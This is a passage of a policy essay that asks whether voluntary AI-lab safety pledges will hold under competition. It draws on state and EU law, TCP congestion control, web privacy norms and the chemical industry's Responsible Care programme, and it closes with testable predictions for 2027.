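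The White House Accord of September 2026 is a pledge that Duball calls "self-regulatory". According to Reuters, companies have until December 31 to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. No law penalizes a company that misses either date.

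Parts of the accord could become binding indirectly. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a large developer that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its controls could face a penalty in California. If a company wrote the audits into its SB 53 framework, it would have to carry them out, at least until it changed the framework.

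| Measure | Does it bind? | Authority and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | California statute; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | New York statute; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Yes; the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | EU regulation; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on sale |
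| Safety chapter of the EU code | Companies choose whether to sign, but the duties behind it bind everyone covered | A way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| June 2026 order on early access | No | Executive order inviting companies to take part |
| Export controls | Yes | Federal export law; fines and criminal charges |
| White House Accord | No | Signed promise; no penalty |

### Does copying the pledges into law help?

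The case for turning pledges into law rests on competitive pressure. In the earlier example, where complying alone was very costly, a company that thought its rival had a 50% chance of complying gained 3 on average by breaking the rule. If a law raised that estimate to 90%, the gain would fall to 2.2, and the fine needed to deter a breach would fall from 12 to 8.8. Responsible companies would benefit from such a law even if it only required what they were already doing.

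SB 53 delivers only part of this benefit. Suppose one lab promises two weeks of outside testing before every release and another promises only to test its models internally. The first lab breaks the law if it skips the outside tests, while the second can legally release its model two weeks earlier. Both must publish and keep their promises, so neither can legally gain an advantage by breaking them. But the more careful lab still releases later, which gives it a reason to promise less next time. Companies that promised to honor Do Not Track faced the same disadvantage under FTC enforcement.

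Critics also worry that a law based on existing promises will make weak ones permanent. SB 53 guards against this somewhat by requiring companies to review their frameworks every year and a state agency to recommend whether to update the law's main definitions. But neither requirement raises the minimum a framework must contain. OpenAI's request to extend the law, which came only in response to a hack, shows that a weak statute can become the base for a stronger one.

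The complaint that such laws favor incumbents is fairly weak against SB 53, because the law exempts smaller companies from its most expensive duties. Its flat $1 million penalty does fall harder on a company just above the revenue threshold, where it equals 0.2% of revenue, than on one a hundred times larger. The complaint is stronger against rules that require approval, outside evaluators or long delays, since an established lab can handle them more easily.

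Amodei proposed rules like these in his November essay. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the labs with access like an employee's. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed his call for a slowdown in September.

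David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could have blocked a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale of California's definition of catastrophe. No other agency could have suspended a model. Evaluators could have certified themselves and taken payment from the labs they checked, as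 long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors under such a system would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. TRUSTe's certification of faulty P3P policies is a reason to take his prediction seriously. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

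By the end of November, Amodei had taken a position that fits the charge much less well. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, he writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to escape oversight would be unlikely to ask for all three. But the essay is only an outline, without the legal text that the draft bill had. The final wording on who may audit a lab and who may stop a model would be a better test of Anthropic's motives than either side's description of them.

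Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei from the opposite direction to Sacks. He agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and for that reason objects to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning the race. This is a good argument for having somebody other than the labs write the law, but a poor one for having no law, since the labs would then decide the pace themselves.

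### Have the pledges sped up legislation or delayed it?

SB 53 is the clearest case of pledges helping a law pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. By then most of the leading American labs had published frameworks, and lawmakers could point to these as proof that requiring them was practical. A company that already publishes a framework also loses little when a law requires one, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

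Europe is weaker evidence that pledges speed up legislation. EU lawmakers agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, when hardly any company had a framework, so they did not need the pledges to reach a decision. The pledges supplied much of the content of the European rules later, when the code's drafters needed a practical way to meet the Act's duties.

The evidence for delay comes mostly from Washington. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they would keep them until regulation took effect, and more than three years later Congress has passed no general AI safety law. Trump dismissed calls for regulation and then hosted the signing of a voluntary accord. Similarly, the industry made a generous promise on Do Not Track at the White House in 2012, and no law followed.

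This does not prove that the promises caused the delay. Congress has failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, and Republican leaders had their own reasons to oppose AI regulation. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and he did not argue that the companies' promises had made it unnecessary. The advertising industry fought a Do Not Track law, whereas several heads of AI labs now say they want legislation. Their lobbyists may still oppose bills containing measures that these leaders support in essays.

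The pledges may have affected what the laws contain more than when they pass. American states have required companies to write and publish a framework, which companies were already doing fairly willingly. None of the state laws described here requires a lab to stop when its safeguards are inadequate, the promise that companies have found hardest to keep. Lawmakers might have demanded more if they had not had the frameworks to copy, but the veto of SB 1047 suggests that in California this would have delayed any law by at least another year.

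Congress may soon provide a better test. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have joined the calls for a bill, though the White House may resist one. The accord's deadlines for auditors and standards fall in the same few weeks. The new Congress could require those audits by law, as California did with the frameworks, or treat the accord as a reason to wait.

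## How far the comparison carries over

If the new Congress decides to wait, the labs' promises will have to hold up on their own. The web record suggests that the expensive ones won't, but applying that record to frontier labs takes three premises:

1. Web norms that were costly to follow held only where a gatekeeper or the law stood behind them.
2. The costly parts of AI safety pledges pose the same collaboration problem, with a private gain from breaking the rule.
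3. No difference between the two cases changes the result.

If all three are true, competition will erode the burdensome parts of the pledges unless something makes them binding. Erosion here includes late reports, self-serving interpretations and openly rewritten pledges, as well as outright breaches.

In 2023, Griffin predicted from the failures of unenforced web protocols that AI labs would break their voluntary commitments. Her inference is sound only if those failures are typical and the labs face similar incentives.

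### TCP, the norm that should have failed

TCP, the protocol behind email and most web pages, is older than the web and is the most awkward case for the first premise. It sends data in small packets. When a router receives more packets than it can pass on, it drops some, and the sending computer takes the loss as a sign of crowding and slows down. CUBIC, a common version of TCP, cuts the amount of data in transit to 70% of the previous level and then builds up again. Engineers added the slowdown to TCP after a series of collapses that began in 1986, when computers kept resending packets and little new data got through. For most of TCP's history, nobody punished a sender that refused to slow down.

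A sender can gain by refusing to slow down when a link is congested. In simulations of a crowded link in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1998), a sender that ignored lost packets took most of the capacity while three TCP connections backed off. But everyone can lose when a sender does this. In an example from *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), one sender sends data at 88% of the shared link's capacity, but a slower link further along drops most of it. The combined useful traffic of all four senders falls to 20% of what the shared link could carry. Floyd worried that software makers would advertise a "faster TCP" and set off a spiral of more and more aggressive versions.

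Theorists were even more pessimistic. Garg (2002), in *A game-theoretic approach towards congestion control in communication networks*, concluded that selfish users would inevitably cause a collapse. Akella, Seshan and colleagues, in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, calculated that greedy senders would have done little harm under older versions of TCP but would make the network very inefficient under newer ones.

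The collapse never happened, which counts against predicting that a voluntary norm will fail because it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why computers still slow down

Few people face the choice, since they use whatever version of TCP comes with their computer. Princeton CITP's *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons* considers the theory that Microsoft, which supplied most of that software, wanted a working internet, but asks why nobody sold add-on products that cheat. Some early browsers did something similar by opening several connections to the same site at once, which gets them a larger share of the bandwidth without changing TCP. A later web standard recommended that browsers open no more than two connections per server.

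Senders may also gain too little from cheating to bother. *Near Rationality and Competitive Equilibria in Networked Systems* argues that on a network with many senders, ordinary TCP can serve a sender almost as well as its best choice. Floyd adds that on links with few users, a sender that sends too fast delays its own packets and loses more of them.

*Architectural innovation* (Avramopoulos, 2012) offers a different explanation based on the repeated game, in which senders keep using TCP because the others would abandon it if they didn't. This seems less likely, because the model assumes that every sender can observe what all the others did in each round. A real sender detects only that packets went missing, and its software then slows down, which is the opposite of retaliation.

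Networks have also come to depend less on senders' voluntary restraint. Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, suggest that competition between senders' algorithms now seldom determines how bandwidth is divided. Internet providers hold each customer to the speed the customer pays for and keep customers' traffic apart, so a download that takes more than its share mostly slows other devices in the same home. Video makes up most of the data, and a video stream can use only so much capacity. Brown and colleagues examined about 4,100 speed-test connections that had enough data to analyze. Only 35 were not limited by the application or the receiving computer and did not appear to run over a cellular network. They present their idea as a hypothesis that this kind of data cannot settle. If they are right, internet providers have become gatekeepers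 for TCP, though no one really planned it.

Large companies did change the rule where slowing down hurt them. In 2016 Google introduced a version of the rule called BBR, which largely ignores lost packets. It estimates how much data the route can carry and keeps at most twice that amount in transit. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) cites an estimate that BBR already carried more than 40% of downstream internet traffic by late 2019, and reports that Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify adopted it mainly to send data faster. *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness* (Rüth, Kunze and Hohlfeld, 2019) tested traffic from six major content providers under home-user conditions and found that some algorithms took much more than an equal share. Better queue management in the router reduced the unfairness.

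A TCP sender can gain by being greedy, so TCP isn't just a coordination problem. But most senders gain very little, and the companies with more to gain have loosened the rule without abandoning restraint. The most pessimistic theorists were right that senders had an incentive to be greedy, but they overestimated it. People could make the same mistake about AI pledges, because it is much easier to see that a lab would gain something by breaking one than to estimate how much.

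Mishra and colleagues predict that BBR's advantage over the older version of TCP will shrink as more companies adopt it, until nobody gains by switching in either direction. A company that keeps the older version can then carry on without being squeezed out. In a race between AI labs, by contrast, a lab that keeps a strict safety rule while its rivals drop theirs may fall further behind with each new model.

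### How much of the first premise survives

Anthropic is another exception besides TCP. It says its user-triggered fetcher still obeys robots.txt, although some users presumably want the pages it skips and no gatekeeper or law requires it to skip all of them. A more defensible premise is that burdensome norms have rarely held across a whole industry for long without enforcement. One company can follow such a norm voluntarily for years, but an industry-wide norm also has to hold for the company that cares least about it.

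The argument would be circular if we inferred that a norm costs companies little from the fact that they keep it. Researchers have estimated what an opt-out from tracking costs the advertising industry, but nobody has a comparable figure for the text that GPTBot skips when it obeys robots.txt. GPTBot's good record is therefore only weak evidence for or against the idea that companies keep the norms that cost them little.

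Enforcement doesn't guarantee success either, as the many websites that still ignore Global Privacy Control show.

### Were the failures picked because they failed?

Do Not Track and P3P are well known partly because they went wrong. Voluntary rules that work attract few lawsuits or angry articles, so a history based on famous cases will make such rules look worse than they are.

*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) avoided some of this bias by reviewing the leading American efforts at privacy self-regulation between 1997 and 2007, whether or not they had survived. Of the five that industry ran, three had disappeared by 2011. One of the three, BBBOnline's privacy program, had several hundred member companies in its early years and handled consumer complaints. A fourth, the Online Privacy Alliance, still had a website but had done little of substance since 2001.

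The fifth was the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code later figured in the FTC's case against Google. It began in 1999, when the FTC was interested in targeted advertising, and by 2003, when the FTC's attention was elsewhere, it had two members. It recovered around 2008, when the FTC became interested again. Gellman and Dixon also found that these groups typically wrote their rules in private and had few or no consumer representatives on their boards. Griffin similarly complained that academics and civil society groups had little part in shaping the 2023 White House commitments.

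Five programs are a small sample, and Gellman and Dixon left out TRUSTe and anything that happened quietly inside trade associations. The RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, reviewed more than 150 voluntary schemes from several industries and found that over 80% performed poorly on at least one measure, according to Howe (2015) in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation*. That figure sounds worse than it is, since a decent scheme can fail one measure out of several. A more useful figure, from The Ecologist's *Voluntary schemes cannot replace environmental regulation*, is that nearly two-thirds of the schemes missed most of their targets or failed to get more than half of their industry to comply.

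The RSPB campaigns for environmental regulation, so it had an interest in finding that voluntary schemes fail. Even so, by its figures perhaps a third of them do reasonably well, though many of those may have set easy targets. A voluntary scheme is thus more likely to fail than succeed, but failure is far from certain.

These schemes also come from a biased sample of industries. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that they arise in industries the public already considers unsafe or untrustworthy. Such codes are therefore weak evidence about business in general, but they may still be a good guide to AI, because the labs made their promises amid similar worries.

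The web cases are also not fully independent of one another. Google and Microsoft appear in almost all of them, usually under American law and often with advertising money at stake. The cases should count as a few related observations, which is a good reason to look at an industry with different companies and products.

### The chemical industry's promise

American chemical companies made such a promise in October 1989. Public opinion of them had fallen badly after several accidents, especially the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a program called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

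The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they specified activities and left the results to each company. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but it decided by how much and could count a plan to use less office paper as waste reduction. Chief executives signed an annual assessment of their own company's progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

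King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. Factories had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, so the researchers could follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones.
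2. They estimated how much a facility of the same size and line of business would normally emit that year, and scored each facility on the difference.
3. They combined the scores for each company and compared how fast members and nonmembers improved.

Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during those years, so that test had little data to draw on. The safe conclusion is that Responsible Care did not visibly speed up its members' progress. It may have slowed that progress, if membership protected companies from outside pressure.

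The data may make members look dirtier than they were if members reported their emissions more carefully, and the program had goals besides reducing pollution. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, also fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that the program may not have caused. AI labs could do the same. Their models may well become safer in some respects after a pledge, but that alone won't show that the pledge was the reason.

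From 2005 the association required members to get certified by an outside party, much as the White House Accord requires labs to hire auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. Neither result proves that the effect was zero.

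Outside checks have worked better elsewhere. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American factories and found that those adopting ISO 14001, an independently verified environmental management standard, started out cleaner than others and then improved further. King later concluded, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs have both impartial checks and pressure from regulators or activists.

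### Do the labs face the same problem?

The second premise fits some pledges much better than others. Every lab has a selfish reason to protect its model weights from ordinary thieves, because a rival could use them. Keeping out the most capable governments is far more expensive, and much of the benefit goes to the public, so only that part of the pledge resembles the problem that robots.txt poses. Publishing a safety report costs little. A halt is a pure collaboration problem, since the lab that stops bears the loss while everyone shares the reduction in risk.

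A collaboration problem also requires that each lab prefer restraint by everyone to restraint by no one. The leaders of several rival labs backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which suggests that their labs have this preference, although leaders give up nothing by supporting a slowdown in public. A lab that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that expects to win the race, might prefer that nobody slow down.

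In the model, that lab's P is at least as large as its R. The threat that cooperation will collapse doesn't deter the lab, because the lab wants that collapse, so only an outside penalty can make it follow the rule. If the second premise is wrong in this way, voluntary pledges are less likely to hold than the web record suggests.

The comparison could also be too pessimistic. If each lab expects to do better when all labs comply than when it alone breaks the rule, it needs only enough assurance that the others will comply. Inspections might then be enough without fines. Whether labs are in this position depends largely on how much a breach would hurt the lab that commits it, and labs differ from crawler operators in this respect.

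### Differences that favor the labs

A lab that releases a dangerous model could be sued, lose its customers or be shut down, while a company whose crawler ignores robots.txt risks less harm to itself. The record of Responsible Care suggests that companies keep voluntary commitments better when breaking them would hurt the company itself. Members of the program seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable companies, but they did poorly on pollution. An accident damages the company's own plant, while the neighbors breathe most of the pollution.

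But a company can't lose more than everything it has. In the earlier payoffs, a lab earns 5 in a year when it breaks the rule alone and 3 when all comply. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, its income from all later years of compliance is worth 30 today. Breaking the rule once gains it 2, so the breach pays unless it adds at least 2/30, or about 7 percentage points, to the chance of ruining the company. A breach that adds one point costs the lab only 0.3 in later income on average. Self-interest should therefore prevent carelessness that would probably cause an accident, but it does much less to prevent labs from taking a small risk of a disaster whose victims are mostly other people.

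It also helps that frontier labs are few and well known, so a regulator knows whom to ask, unlike a site owner dealing with an anonymous scraper. King and Lenox report the political scientist Joseph Rees's view that self-regulation in the American nuclear industry succeeded because the industry had a strong regulator and few members, and because regulation limited economic competition among them. The industry's own institute twice passed its assessment of a member to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Frontier labs, by contrast, compete fiercely, and among their regulators only the European Commission has powers of that kind over safety in general.

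Employees and governments also watch labs more closely than anyone watched the early crawlers. Employees can leave for a rival or report a breach, and several governments asked questions after the hacks of 2026. It is unclear how long governments will keep watching, given how quickly the FTC lost interest in targeted advertising.

### Differences that make matters worse

AI labs have more to gain from defecting than crawler operators do. A crawler operator decides about one site at a time and can usually do without any single one, while a lab decides about a product on which much of its revenue may depend. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, delaying it for 30 more days of testing costs $300 million, before counting customers who move to a rival in the meantime. The lab can recover some of that revenue later, but it may never regain a lost lead.

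Outsiders also see less of a lab's conduct than a site owner sees of a crawler's in server logs, so even a severe penalty for breaking a commitment may not deter much.

Some AI failures could not be corrected afterwards. Engineers repaired both TCP and the certificate system after they had failed, but nobody can retrieve stolen model weights, and after a large enough disaster there might be no chance to write a better rule. Unlike the other differences, this one makes it more dangerous to wait and see whether a lab will break its promise, without making the lab more likely to break it. A forecast too uncertain to justify a law on robots.txt might therefore still justify one on model weights.

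Several differences affect the result, but in opposite directions, so the third premise fails as stated. The comparison supports a narrower forecast that a promise will probably weaken when it is burdensome to keep, hard for outsiders to check and easy to rewrite, and when a rival is close behind. A lab with a comfortable lead may keep the same promise for years.

### Five pledges and what would refute the forecast

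The table applies the five conditions derived earlier to five pledges, as the rules stood in early December 2026.

| Pledge | Cheap to keep? | Duty defined? | Breach visible? | Penalty? | Costly to leave or rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | Mostly | Partly; labs dispute which models count | A missing report is; a misleading one often isn't | Yes, under California's law | Yes; a lab can't waive the legal duty to publish |
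| Allow outside testing before release | Less so as tests get longer | Poorly; access and time vary | To the testers | In Europe; little in the United States | Only where European rules apply |
| Protect model weights | Basic security is; stopping capable states isn't | Poorly; labs mostly choose their own standard | Rarely | Some, under European and California law | No; a lab can lower its own standard |
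| Halt at a capability threshold | No, if a rival is close | By the lab itself | Partly; the lab does the measuring | None specific to halting in the United States; the EU can restrict a model | No; Anthropic has already rewritten its rule |
| Hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | Yes | The date is; the audit standards come later | Yes, if the lab names the auditor | None in law | Only in reputation |

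Each row leads to a prediction for 2027. The time limits below are judgment calls, but without them almost any outcome could count as a success for the theory.

| Pledge | Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish one within three months of each flagship release, though some are late or thin | One of them sells a flagship model for more than three months without a report |
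| Allow outside testing before release | Testers still get access, but less time when a rival has just released a comparable model | Testers at most frontier labs get at least as much time in those cases as in others |
| Protect model weights | Labs keep ordinary protections and postpone or redefine those meant to stop the most capable attackers | Independent inspectors confirm that most frontier labs meet that higher standard, with no law requiring it |
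| Halt at a capability threshold | A lab that lacks the promised safeguards, with a rival close behind, goes ahead or changes the rule | A lab in that position stops for three months or more, until its safeguards are ready, without a government order |
| Hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | At least five of the six companies name one by the end of January | Two or more have not named one by then |

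The prediction about halting has the most support, because that pledge does badly on nearly every condition. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 doesn't refute it, since no written threshold seems to have required the pause. The prediction about testing time is much less certain. Nobody publishes a consistent record of how long testers get, so someone would have to start collecting one to check it. Nobody can show that the prediction about model weights is wrong unless labs let inspectors in, which is a reason to want inspectors.

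New laws will make some of the results harder to interpret. If labs publish their reports in 2027, it may be because California, New York and the EU require it, whereas the forecast is about non-binding promises. Promises about auditors and halts are cleaner tests, but hiring an auditor on time is only the easy part. Responsible Care's experience with certification suggests that the response to the first bad finding matters more, especially whether a company delays a release because of it.

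The pattern across the pledges will be more informative than any single result. If labs keep the easy promises and neglect the burdensome ones, that supports the idea that competitive pressure determines which promises they keep. If they mainly care about their image, they should neglect whatever outsiders can't see, even when it is easy to do, such as limiting which employees can copy the model weights. An inspector who found that labs kept the easy, hidden promises while openly abandoning burdensome ones would have good evidence that the burden of a promise matters more to them than publicity.
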